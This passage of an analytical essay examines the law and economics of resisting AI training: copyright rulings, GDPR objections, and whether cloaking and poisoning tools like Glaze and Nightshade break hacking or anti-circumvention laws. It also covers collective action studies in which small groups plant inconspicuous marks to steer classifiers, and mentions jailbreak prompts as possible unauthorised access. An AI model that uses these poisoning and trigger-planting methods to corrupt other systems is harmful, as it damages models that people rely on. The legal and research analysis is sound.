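Neither ruling binds other courts. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware had already rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a start-up used the publisher's legal summaries to train a research tool. The start-up's position was weaker than Anthropic's or Meta's because its tool did not generate text and competed directly with the publisher. That case went to a federal appeals court. In the New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, both sides asked Judge Stein in September 2026 to decide on fair use without a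 trial. News publishers should find it easier than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs to show that they have lost business, because their readers now ask chatbots the questions that news articles answer.

### Britain and Japan

British law has an exception for non-commercial research but none for commercial training. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception like the EU's. It would let developers train on works they could lawfully access unless the owners objected in machine-readable form. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it. Only about 3% of respondents to the government's online questionnaire supported the proposal, though creators had far more reason to respond than anyone else.

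Respondents argued that individuals and small businesses couldn't object on every platform and for every copy of their work, especially with the existing tools. The government was also concerned that those tools weren't standardised and didn't allow fine control. According to Pinsent Masons, it has shelved the proposal while it gathers more evidence, and won't change copyright law until it is confident that reform will work.

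Owners in the UK have therefore kept the strongest rule, but they have trouble enforcing it. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of Stable Diffusion, then dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that bringing the finished model into the country was like importing a pirated copy. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model didn't store Getty's pictures. A developer can thus avoid the British requirement for permission by training abroad. This is one reason an EU-style duty on anyone who sells a model may protect owners better than a stricter rule about copying.

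Japan has the most permissive law of the four. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company, copy works for information analysis without offering owners an opt-out. As Utsunomiya and colleagues note, the exception doesn't apply when the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Guidance issued by Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 gives an owner's refusal some indirect weight. If a site blocks crawlers and its owner seems likely to sell the material as a dataset for analysis, a developer that gets around the block may lose the exception's protection. The guidance also excludes from the exception any training that aims to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. Fine-tuning a model on one illustrator's drawings could therefore fall outside the exception if the model is meant to recreate her characters, but probably not if it learns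 only her general style.

### Objecting under data protection law

Works often contain personal data, and an artist's posts on a social network are usually personal data themselves. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that doesn't ask for consent needs another legal basis. Developers usually claim a "legitimate interest", which requires that the processing is necessary for a lawful purpose and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that purpose. Article 21 lets anyone object to such processing on grounds relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

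On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to issue an urgent order stopping Meta from training its models on public posts by adult users in Europe. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia had requested the order. Meta had announced that it would start the training on 27 May and use these posts unless users filled in an objection form.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and saw no equally effective way to pursue it with less data. When they weighed this interest against those of users, they counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and that it had promised to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users also had notice and could object or make their posts private. Meta had promised to honour every objection, which is more than Article 21 requires. The judges examined the law only briefly, as is normal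 in urgent proceedings, so another court could still reach a different result after a full trial.

The objection form kept the posts of people who used it out of training, but it also helped make training on everyone else's posts legal. In Szpunar's reading of copyright law, a right to object is similarly one of the conditions for using the work of people who don't object.

An illustrator on Instagram may get more protection from objecting under data protection law than from her copyright. By joining, she gave Meta a broad licence to use what she posts, so an infringement claim against Meta itself would be difficult. Data protection law applies regardless of that licence. But the objection form covers only her own posts, so Meta may still train on a fan's public post of the same drawing.

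### Why a later fix may not help

Developers can try to reduce a work's influence after training. They can filter a model's answers, or use machine unlearning, which adjusts the parameters to remove what the model learned from particular examples. Ideally, the adjusted model would behave exactly like one that had never seen the work:

$$P^{*}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{retrained}}(y\mid x)$$

The left side is the probability that the adjusted model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the right side is the same probability for a model retrained from scratch without the work. In practice nobody can guarantee this for a large model, but Utsunomiya and colleagues assume it for the sake of argument and conclude that liability would remain. They reason that infringement is complete at the moment of unlawful copying, much as a thief who returns the goods has still stolen them.

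*Bartz* supports them on this point. Anthropic later bought printed copies of some of the books it had pirated, and Alsup held that this might reduce the damages but wouldn't excuse the original downloads. The argument is weaker when applied to training in general. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright and say that the purpose of generative models rules out fair use, but Alsup and Chhabria both found that purpose transformative. Where fair use or the EU exception covers the training, there is no infringement to cure.

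They also argue that the model may itself be an unlawful copy, because its parameters are stored permanently and people can sometimes extract works from them. If so, a filter that hides the work from users doesn't remove the copy. Courts are divided on this. The High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion didn't contain copies of Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German songs, because simple prompts produced the lyrics. It also held that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover these copies. The rulings differ partly because the lyrics were clear evidence of memorisation. Most works appear too rarely in the training data for a model to reproduce them like this, so their owners would struggle to prove that a copy exists.

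Under Szpunar's approach, a chatbot provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken adequate measures against them. A provider with a good filter could therefore avoid liability for its chatbot's answers but still be liable for how it got the training data.

Data protection law is more open to letting companies remedy unlawful training afterwards. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that if a company trains on personal data unlawfully but then makes the model anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. Regulators could still fine the company, and it would have to show that nobody could realistically extract personal data from the model.

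Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading them about how it used the technology. Utsunomiya and colleagues think courts may sometimes have to order deletion in copyright cases too, because the value of the copied works remains in the model's parameters. Everalbum was a small app and lost one feature, but a court would find it much harder to justify deleting, over one owner's works, a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and serves millions of people. Most owners who win can therefore expect money at best.

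## The law on cloaking, poisoning and removing protection

An owner who expects little from a lawsuit can turn to self-help, which means protecting her interests without going to court. The law allows a good deal of it. A landowner may build a fence, and publishers of maps and directories have long planted invented entries to catch copiers. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), four of the fictitious listings a telephone company had planted in its directory turned up in a rival's. The telephone company lost because an alphabetical list of names and numbers isn't original enough for copyright, not because it had planted fakes.

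The law also limits self-help, so an owner can't do whatever she likes to somebody who wrongs her. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun in their empty farmhouse and wounded a thief. A faulty model is, however, a far less serious harm than a gunshot wound.

No one is known to have been sued or prosecuted for cloaking or poisoning work to resist AI training, so views on the owner's liability are based on older cases. Courts have begun to rule on trainers' conduct, but only in cases about crawlers that ignored instructions or got past technical barriers. No court is known to have ruled on whether a trainer may remove a cloak.

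### Changing one's own pictures

An illustrator who owns the copyright in a drawing may alter it and publish whichever version she likes. Moral rights, which in many countries let authors object to distortions of their work, don't prevent this because they belong to her. *Protective Poison*, a post from UBC's Allard School of Law, considers whether an AI company could claim that poison violates the integrity of its model, but notes that models have no moral rights. A stock-photo site that cloaked a photographer's pictures without asking her would run a greater risk of infringing her moral rights, at least if the texture was visible enough to hurt her reputation.

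Fordham IPLJ's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* describes Glaze as a sort of self-defence and Nightshade as something more aggressive. That describes the tools fairly, but self-defence would be a weak legal argument for using them. People may take reasonable steps to protect property against a wrongful intrusion, and if the training is fair use, it isn't wrongful. An illustrator who uses these tools would do better to argue that she has done nothing to anyone else's computer.

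### Poison and the US hacking law

A developer who disagreed would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Much of it concerns people who access a computer without permission. A poisoner doesn't obviously do this, since the developer's crawler visits her site. In 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, read "access" narrowly in a dispute over shopping with an AI browser. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court thought that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, though Perplexity's software helped. Someone who only publishes a picture is even further from accessing a developer's computers than Perplexity was from accessing Amazon's.

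Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a prompt written to get past a chatbot's restrictions can count as unauthorised access. He relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court asked whether a "gate" was up or down. A developer might try to extend this argument to pictures designed to get past its data filters. But Kilovaty writes about people who use the system themselves, and a filter that discards unsuitable pictures isn't much like a gate that keeps people out.

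Another clause of the CFAA doesn't require access and covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Nearly every computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

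In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) applied this clause to an experiment in which poisoned medical data changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%. They thought prosecutors could plausibly treat the poisoned examples as the transmitted code and the faulty model as the damage. They were less sure about systems that learn from the public, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because it is hard to say when harmless input becomes malicious or when such a model counts as damaged. Models trained on the open web also learn from what the public writes, so they are more like Tay than like a hospital's dosing system.

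The table applies the clause to four kinds of resistance. The assessments are arguments, and no court has tested them.

| Case | Knowing transmission | Intent to damage | Damage without authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glazed portfolio | Probably, once a crawler downloads it | Weak, since the artist wants to hide her style | Weak, since the model never had that style |
| Nightshade image | Probably, once a crawler downloads it | Arguable, since the tool works by corrupting a concept | Possible, but one image has almost no effect |
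| Page that feeds crawlers faulty code | Yes | Strong if the operators announce it | Possible if the developer can trace the harm |
| False posts on someone else's platform | Yes, to the platform | Usually weak for jokes | Weak if a search tool merely repeats a page |

An illustrator who protects her portfolio with Glaze faces little legal risk. She would be content if nobody trained on her pictures, and if someone fine-tunes a model to mimic her and it draws in the wrong style, they still have the base model they started with.

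Nightshade is riskier because its users know that it teaches models false associations. The Chicago group says it wants to make licensing attractive, but a good motive doesn't rule out intent to damage. A user's best protection is probably that it's hard to prove she caused any harm. A company that sues over this kind of damage usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. It can include the cost of investigating, but it would have to connect that cost to her pictures among thousands of other people's.

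Poison Fountain faces much more legal risk. It says on its website that it intends to damage AI systems, and the pages it supplies contain code. The CFAA also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so a prosecutor wouldn't necessarily have to prove that a model was ruined. The project's anonymous source says its members work for AI companies, and if so, they could also lose their jobs.

The hardest element is authorisation. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union had its members flood a building company with calls and emails. A federal appeals court rejected the company's claim of unauthorised access, because anyone could call or email it, but let the claim of intentional damage go ahead. By that reasoning, a developer that collects public pages hasn't agreed to any harm those pages may do.

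However, the union sent its messages to the company, while a poisoned picture stays on the artist's server until a crawler requests it. That difference alone may not protect the artist, since someone whose website infects visitors with a virus can't defend himself by saying they chose to visit. The better distinction is that a virus acts on the visitor's computer by itself, whereas a poisoned picture does nothing until a developer trains on it. The artist's position is stronger if the crawler ignored a posted refusal, and weaker if she used hidden links to attract it.

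False posts also raise free-speech issues, because the US Constitution protects satire and many false statements, though not defamation. DuckDuckGo's rabies answer is poor evidence of damage because the search tool worked as designed.

Researchers have some additional protection. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a May 2022 Justice Department policy under which federal prosecutors should decline to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy should cover a laboratory that poisons its own models to study the effects, but not a protester who wants commercial chatbots to fail.

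### British law, tort and contract

Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the American clause. It forbids an act in relation to a computer if the person knows the act is unauthorised and either intends it to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about whether it will. A Nightshade user therefore couldn't rely only on having hoped that developers would filter out her pictures.

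*DPP v Lennon* (2006) concerned a teenager who sent about five million emails to his former employer. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email doesn't extend to messages meant to disrupt its system. A British court might treat a page of faulty code the same way. A glazed portfolio would again be the hardest case to prosecute. Liability for joke posts would depend mainly on whether their writers meant to impair a system or knew they might. It is unclear whether putting a file on one's own website is an act "in relation to" a crawler operator's computer.

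A developer could also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The nearest claim in the United States is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's belongings. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent Intel's staff mass emails criticising the company. California's Supreme Court ruled for him because the emails hadn't damaged Intel's computers or stopped them working properly. The developer would therefore need evidence that the poison worked, and might have to explain why it trained on unchecked data. As Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2018, courts had no industry standard for judging whether a developer had taken enough care. A person harmed by a program containing the faulty code might sue both the developer and the poisoner, but tracing the fault to one web page would be very difficult.

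An artist who posts work on her own site has normally agreed to no terms with the AI companies that crawl it. Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* is therefore wrong, in her case, to claim that artists probably violate those companies' terms of service by using Glaze before they post. If she posts on a platform, its terms may forbid harmful files, and it could delete her account.

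An artist who licenses pictures to a developer should supply the clean originals, because delivering poisoned versions would probably breach the contract. She should also be careful about donating altered pictures. *Protective Poison* warns that poison can end up in datasets built with the creators' consent.

### Developers' duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats poisoning as a security problem for AI companies. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to include appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a more general cybersecurity duty. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$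 calculations.

A small company with an ordinary image generator may fall outside both rules. The Act does not forbid artists to poison their pictures, but national criminal law might, because a 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional, unauthorised interference with computer systems and data. The argument over whether poisoning is unauthorised is therefore much the same as in the United States.

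### Ignoring robots.txt

In the United States, data owners who accuse an AI trainer of bypassing their protection usually rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It distinguishes access controls, which restrict who can reach a work, from copy controls, which let people reach a work but stop them from copying it. The law bans bypassing access controls and supplying tools primarily designed to bypass them. For copy controls, it bans only supplying the tools. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* explains that Congress left bypassing copy controls legal because copying can be fair use.

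A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is the simplest example.

The publisher Ziff Davis argued that its robots.txt files were access controls and that OpenAI's GPTBot had circumvented them. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which doesn't control access to a lawn (quoted in Goldman, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). A crawler needs no key or password to fetch the page, so disregarding the request isn't circumvention. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, calls this the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

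Ziff Davis then asked to amend its complaint to allege that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Stein (2025) denied the request in *Opinion & Order*, three days after the first ruling. Even by Ziff Davis's own account, robots.txt works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it, so the new allegations didn't make the claim viable.

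The decision covers only access controls. Goldman notes that it doesn't settle whether ignoring robots.txt could be trespass or a violation of the CFAA, though he thinks the comparison with a lawn sign helps scrapers against those claims too. The publisher's ordinary copyright claims against OpenAI continued.

### Getting past real barriers

Owners have done better in court when they could show that they had a working technical barrier. Most of the 2026 cases involve YouTube's "rolling cipher" or Google's SearchGuard. The rolling cipher hides the address of each audio or video file behind a code that changes periodically. SearchGuard uses puzzles and other tests to keep automated visitors out of Google's search results.

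| Case | Barrier | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Cordova v. Huneault* (reaction videos, not AI) | Rolling cipher | Claim survived in January |
| *Sony Music v. Uncharted Labs* (the music generator Udio) | Rolling cipher | Claim survived in April |
| *Google v. SerpApi* | SearchGuard | Dismissed in July, but Google amended its complaint |
| *Reddit v. SerpApi* | SearchGuard | Access-control claims survived in July |
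| *UMG v. Suno* (another music generator) | Rolling cipher | Judge allowed the claim in August |

The rulings for the owners came early in each case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, and none found a developer liable. Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, said he couldn't yet tell whether the cipher controls access or copying, because the record labels hadn't explained enough about how it works. In a 2022 case, a federal judge in Connecticut found that Yout, a program for downloading YouTube audio, circumvented an access control. Yout's appeal was still pending in April 2026.

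Suno argues that YouTube's cipher can only be a copy control, because anyone can listen on the site for free. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, wasn't persuaded at this stage. He compared the cipher to DVD encryption, which courts have treated as an access control even though anyone with a licensed player can watch the film. If YouTube's player is the only authorised way to reach the file, software that gets around the player may be illegal.

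In the *Reddit* case, Perplexity allegedly used a scraping tool sold by SerpApi to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. The judge held that Google's SearchGuard could be an access control even though people can read the same results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he compared it to a door that uses face recognition to let in residents but not other visitors. Search Engine Journal reports that Google had lost a similar claim because it hadn't shown that the copyright owners authorised it to use SearchGuard on their works. Reddit had described its agreements in more detail.

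An illustrator who has her own site and copyrights shouldn't have this difficulty, because she can authorise a barrier herself. If the *Reddit* reasoning holds, a puzzle that stops bots but lets readers in would give her a legal claim that a robots.txt file doesn't.

Defendants also argue that many plaintiffs lack standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, not merely a violation of a statute. *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold, 2026) contends that a plaintiff who alleges only that a bot reached a page doesn't meet this requirement. ByteDance (2026) raised the same objection against a group of YouTube creators. The creators have filed six separate suits, against ByteDance, Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, according to ChatGPT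 Is Eating the World.

The judge in *Reddit* found that Reddit had standing to sue. Reddit owned the copyright in some of the posts, and it had plausibly lost licence fees because Perplexity could get the material without paying. SerpApi's tool also undermined the feature that lets users delete what they have written. An illustrator who sells licences could make a similar argument about lost income, but an artist who would never license her work would have to show some other harm.

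Section 1201 appeals to owners partly because fair use may not be a defence to claims under it. Vandevelde and colleagues explain that the Ninth Circuit allows claims over circumvention without any infringement, while another federal appeals court doesn't. The law also allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the minimum for a million files would be $200 million.

Authors Alliance, which generally considers AI training fair use, calls this a misuse of a law about digital locks. Stoltz (2026) warns in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that Reddit's suit threatens research and journalism that depend on analysing public posts. They are right that a lock stops lawful copying as well as unlawful copying.

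### Is a cloak a lock?

A cloak probably doesn't count as an access control under American law. Saylor's order draws on cases in which courts refused to protect a measure that blocks one route to a work but leaves another open. A glazed drawing opens in any browser or training program without a password, and the trainer receives every pixel that the artist published.

The artist could argue that the cloak scrambles the clean drawing, which is the protected work, and that a mimic who removes the cloak unscrambles it. But no authorised program recovers the clean drawing from a glazed file in the way that a licensed DVD player recovers the film from a disc. Noisy upscaling doesn't recover it either. The cloak mainly hides the artist's style, which copyright doesn't protect.

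A cloak also doesn't fit the definition of a copy control, which has to limit the exercise of a right that copyright gives the owner. Anyone can copy a glazed or poisoned drawing perfectly. The artist might argue that Glaze limits people's ability to make new pictures based on hers, but that argument works only if those pictures would infringe her copyright.

Winning that argument would help her little, because bypassing a copy control is legal. Only suppliers of tools designed primarily for bypassing such controls would be liable. LightShed would fit that description better than an upscaler or a general image editor, so the rule could burden researchers who publish attacks without affecting the people who mimic artists' styles.

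ShieldFont more plausibly counts as an access control, because a browser needs the font to show the real words, much as a DVD needs a player. A scraper that used the font's rules to decode the text might therefore be circumventing that control. A scraper that took a screenshot and ran character recognition would not be, because it would be reading the page through the browser, the route the site authorised.

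Section 1202 of the DMCA also forbids people to remove copyright information, such as the creator's name or the terms of use, if they know or should know that this will help infringement. A trainer who strips a photographer's metadata might break this rule, but a cloak carries no such information. Judge Stein let Ziff Davis pursue a Section 1202 claim. But in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to extend the section, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026).

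Cloaks have a better chance of legal protection in Europe. Article 6 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive bans knowingly circumventing copy controls as well as access controls, so it matters less that anyone can open a cloaked file. Its examples of protection include "encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work", and Glaze transforms the work. British law has similar wording.

Two obstacles remain. First, the measure has to prevent or restrict acts that the owner hasn't authorised. A cloak doesn't stop a trainer from copying the file, so a court would have to accept that making the copies useless for training is a restriction. Second, the measure has to achieve its protective purpose. That can't mean it has to be unbreakable, since an unbreakable measure wouldn't need legal protection, but a developer could point to the tests in which ordinary software removed cloaks.

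An artist in the EU can rely more safely on a rights reservation, because a valid one binds commercial developers whether or not they remove the cloak. The cloak alone probably isn't a reservation, because a developer who detects it with a program like LightShed still wouldn't know whether the artist objects to all training or only to imitation of her style. She therefore needs to state her refusal in robots.txt or metadata as well.

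## What resistance does to bargaining power and the open web

To be paid, a data owner has to make a developer better off with her permission than without it, which doesn't require stopping training altogether. Whether she can do this depends on how much worse the model would be without her work, and on whether the developer can get something equivalent elsewhere.

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) coined the term "data leverage" for the power people have over technology companies because the companies' products depend on data that people produce. People can use this power by withholding or deleting data (a data strike), by poisoning it, or by giving it to a competitor instead, and a credible threat to do so may be enough.

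### Why a data strike has to be large or well aimed

The main obstacle to a data strike is that each extra example usually improves a model less than the one before. Suppose a model's error $E$ falls in proportion to $N^{-0.1}$, where $N$ is the amount of data. If a tenth of the data disappears, or half of it, the error rises by these factors:

$$0.9^{-0.1}\approx 1.01\qquad\qquad 0.5^{-0.1}\approx 1.07$$

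A strike by one owner in ten would thus raise the error by about 1%, which few users would notice. Vincent and colleagues suggest narrower strikes. Fans of one film genre could delete their ratings to spoil recommendations for that genre, or organisers could recruit the few users who contribute most.

Deleting data does not change a model already trained on it unless the company retrains the model. Many people also leave a service without deleting anything. Vincent and colleagues cite research finding that only a minority of people who had left the dating app Grindr tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

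Some fan-fiction writers have withheld their work by taking down public stories, and others have tried to poison training data by writing sexually explicit ones, according to *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists. But work is hard to withhold once it is on someone else's platform. When the programming site Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their old answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended accounts.

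### How a small group can steer a model

A group can sometimes do more by changing its data than by removing it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar et al., 2023) studies a freelancing platform that trains a classifier to tag résumés with skills. A group of freelancers adds the same inconspicuous mark to their résumés and labels them with the tag they want. The group succeeds if the classifier learns to give that tag to any résumé with the mark.

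Let $\alpha$ be the share of the training data that the group controls. Its success $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that an ordinary résumé gets the chosen tag once someone adds the mark. If the platform trains the best possible classifier on the data it receives, then:

$$S(\alpha)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest share of ordinary résumés that could already carry the mark, and $\Delta$ is the biggest lead any other tag has over the group's tag among those résumés.

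The proof starts from the best classifier, which gives each marked résumé the tag most common among identical résumés in the training data. The group loses on a text only if its own copies, weighted by $\alpha$, don't exceed the other tag's lead among everyone else's copies, weighted by $1-\alpha$. That lead is at most $\Delta$ times the number of everyone else's copies. Marked résumés make up at most $\xi$ of everyone else's résumés, so adding up the texts on which the group loses gives a failure rate of at most $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\xi\Delta$.

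Suppose a platform has 100,000 résumés, the mark appears in 0.1% of ordinary ones ($\xi=0.001$), and the leading tag there is 80 percentage points ahead of the group's ($\Delta=0.8$). A group of 500 people has $\alpha=0.005$:

$$S\ \ge\ 1-\frac{0.995}{0.005}\times 0.001\times 0.8\ \approx\ 0.84$$

To guarantee 90% success, the group needs:

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac{\xi\Delta}{(1-0.9)+\xi\Delta}=\frac{0.0008}{0.1008}\approx 0.0079$$

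That is about 794 people. If the mark appeared in 10% of ordinary résumés instead, about 44% of everyone on the platform would need to participate, by the same calculation. The mark's rarity matters for the same reason as in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 real résumés, training a small language model more than 2,000 times. The group succeeded nearly every time with fewer than a hundred altered résumés. When members could change the text but not the tags, they needed a few hundred.

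Data owners can't easily use this kind of resistance to win a licence fee. The freelancers want the platform to treat them well, and planting an association in its training data achieves that directly. An illustrator only wants an image generator's developer to leave her work out or pay for it, and planting an association doesn't directly achieve either. The platform also can't discard its freelancers' résumés without losing the people it serves, whereas a developer with billions of pictures can drop hers.

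### Later experiments

A real group wouldn't know $\xi$ or $\Delta$. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) describes how members can pool their own data to estimate what they need to know before anyone takes a risk. At 95% confidence, the error term for an estimated share is about 12 percentage points with 100 members and 1.2 with 10,000. A group that makes up 1% of a large platform can therefore plan much better than one that makes up 1% of a small platform, so large platforms may be more vulnerable.

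Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which two groups planted different signals in résumés. A group's success rate could fall from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to cases with several groups by subtracting a second penalty, which grows when other groups use the same signal for a different purpose. For example, artists who want the prompt "dragon" to produce cats could weaken the efforts of artists who want it to produce cars, even though both groups would be content with a model that can't draw dragons.

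Privacy protection can weaken a group as well. In differentially private training, a company limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowding Out the Noise* that this reduces a group's influence, because the method doesn't distinguish a coordinated signal from someone's personal details.

Music recommendation is a more encouraging case. In simulations for *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), users promoted a new song by choosing where to put it in their playlists. Groups controlling as few as 60 playlists got it recommended up to 25 times as often as its frequency in the training data would suggest. Other recommendations barely changed, so the platform would have little reason to object. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which covers the same research,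 leaves an app for coordinating such a campaign to future work.

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare. They fine-tuned a small Llama language model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage affected the model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers in each of five training runs. For other questions about the same companies, the volunteers' passages ranked no higher than expected by chance. Passages with specific commitments and dates had the most influence.

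Brazilek and colleagues' experiment supports much less than their conclusion that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its subject. Half of the fine-tuning text came from the campaign, whereas in pretraining the same edits would be a few pages among billions. The comparison passages had nothing to do with animals, so any text on animal welfare might have had the same effect. The team also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot tells people. Gnauck belongs to the volunteer group. Still, Wikipedia editors have an advantage over most data owners, because developers often give Wikipedia's text extra weight in training.

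### Free-riding

Even when a group would gain by resisting, each member may prefer to let the others do the work. Suppose a developer will pay every illustrator \$200 once at least 1,000 of them withhold or poison their pictures, and taking part costs each one \$20 in time. If they all join, each gains \$180. But an illustrator who stays out still gets the \$200 if enough others join. Her decision matters only if exactly 999 others have joined. If she puts the chance of that at 1%, joining raises her expected payment by \$2 and costs her \$20.

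The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem in 1965. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that small groups of similar people often overcome it if they can punish members who don't contribute. Illustrators have neither advantage, since there are hundreds of thousands of them and nobody can see who has poisoned a picture.

Glaze protects an artist's style whatever other artists do, but an artist who uses Nightshade alone gets no benefit, as Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* points out. The magazine also credits the tools with uniting artists in a profession that has rarely formed strong unions. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) compares creators' position with that of industrial workers, who won their rights over decades by building coalitions and electing representatives. Factory workers could stop production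 by walking out, but data owners who withdraw their work can't stop a model that has already been trained on it.

A licensing body that pays only its members would give each owner a reason to join. The three major record companies hardly need such a body, since each controls enough music to bargain alone.

### Who has been paid

The largest known licensing deals have gone to companies with big collections. The Wall Street Journal reported the prices below for The New York Times and for News Corp, the Journal's parent company. Reuters reported those for Reddit and the picture site Freepik. HarperCollins authors made public the offer they received.

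| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, from OpenAI (2024) | Over \$250 million in five years, partly in credits | None announced |
| The New York Times, from Amazon (2025) | \$20–25 million a year | None announced |
| Reddit, from Google (2024) | About \$60 million a year | None for users who wrote the posts |
| Freepik, from two technology companies (2024) | 2–4 cents per picture | Not reported |
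| HarperCollins, reportedly from Microsoft (2024) | \$5,000 per book for three years | Half, for authors who agree |

Individual creators get paid mainly when they still control the rights or have a contract that entitles them to payment. HarperCollins needed its authors' agreement to license their books for AI training and offered them \$2,500 each. In France, where the law gives journalists a share of the income publishers earn from their rights in press publications, Le Monde said it would pass on a quarter of its AI licensing revenue.

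Pictures are much cheaper to license. At Freepik's prices, a developer could license 600 million pictures, as many as LAION-Aesthetic contains, for \$12–24 million. An illustrator with 500 pictures in that collection would get \$10–20 even if the site kept nothing. Ben Zhao hopes poisoning will make licences the cheaper choice, but even if he is right, licensing at these prices wouldn't earn her a living.

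The prices also suggest that developers pay for whole collections they can't easily replace. Meta reportedly considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster just for its books, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

Lawsuits have led directly to some licensing deals. Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno a month later. Both settlements included licences for new products, though Anthropic's settlement with authors included none. Data owners have also sold licences to companies they hadn't sued. The Associated Press licensed its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, five months before The New York Times sued OpenAI, and the Times later sold a licence to Amazon.

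The link between blocking and licensing deals is weaker. Liu and colleagues saw a few sites lift their restrictions on AI crawlers, probably after signing deals, but a publisher would do this whether or not the block had helped it negotiate. No developer is publicly known to have bought a licence because of poisoning. A developer might not admit it, but the pattern of deals doesn't suggest it either. Developers have bought from sellers with lawyers, fresh material and control of their own servers, and illustrators who use Nightshade typically have none of these.

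### What developers can do without

Owners have the most leverage over material that doesn't exist yet. A developer that already has last year's news still needs somebody to report tomorrow's, so its bargaining position is much weaker with a newspaper than with a novelist whose books it copied in 2021. This is probably why recent deals so often cover retrieval as well as training.

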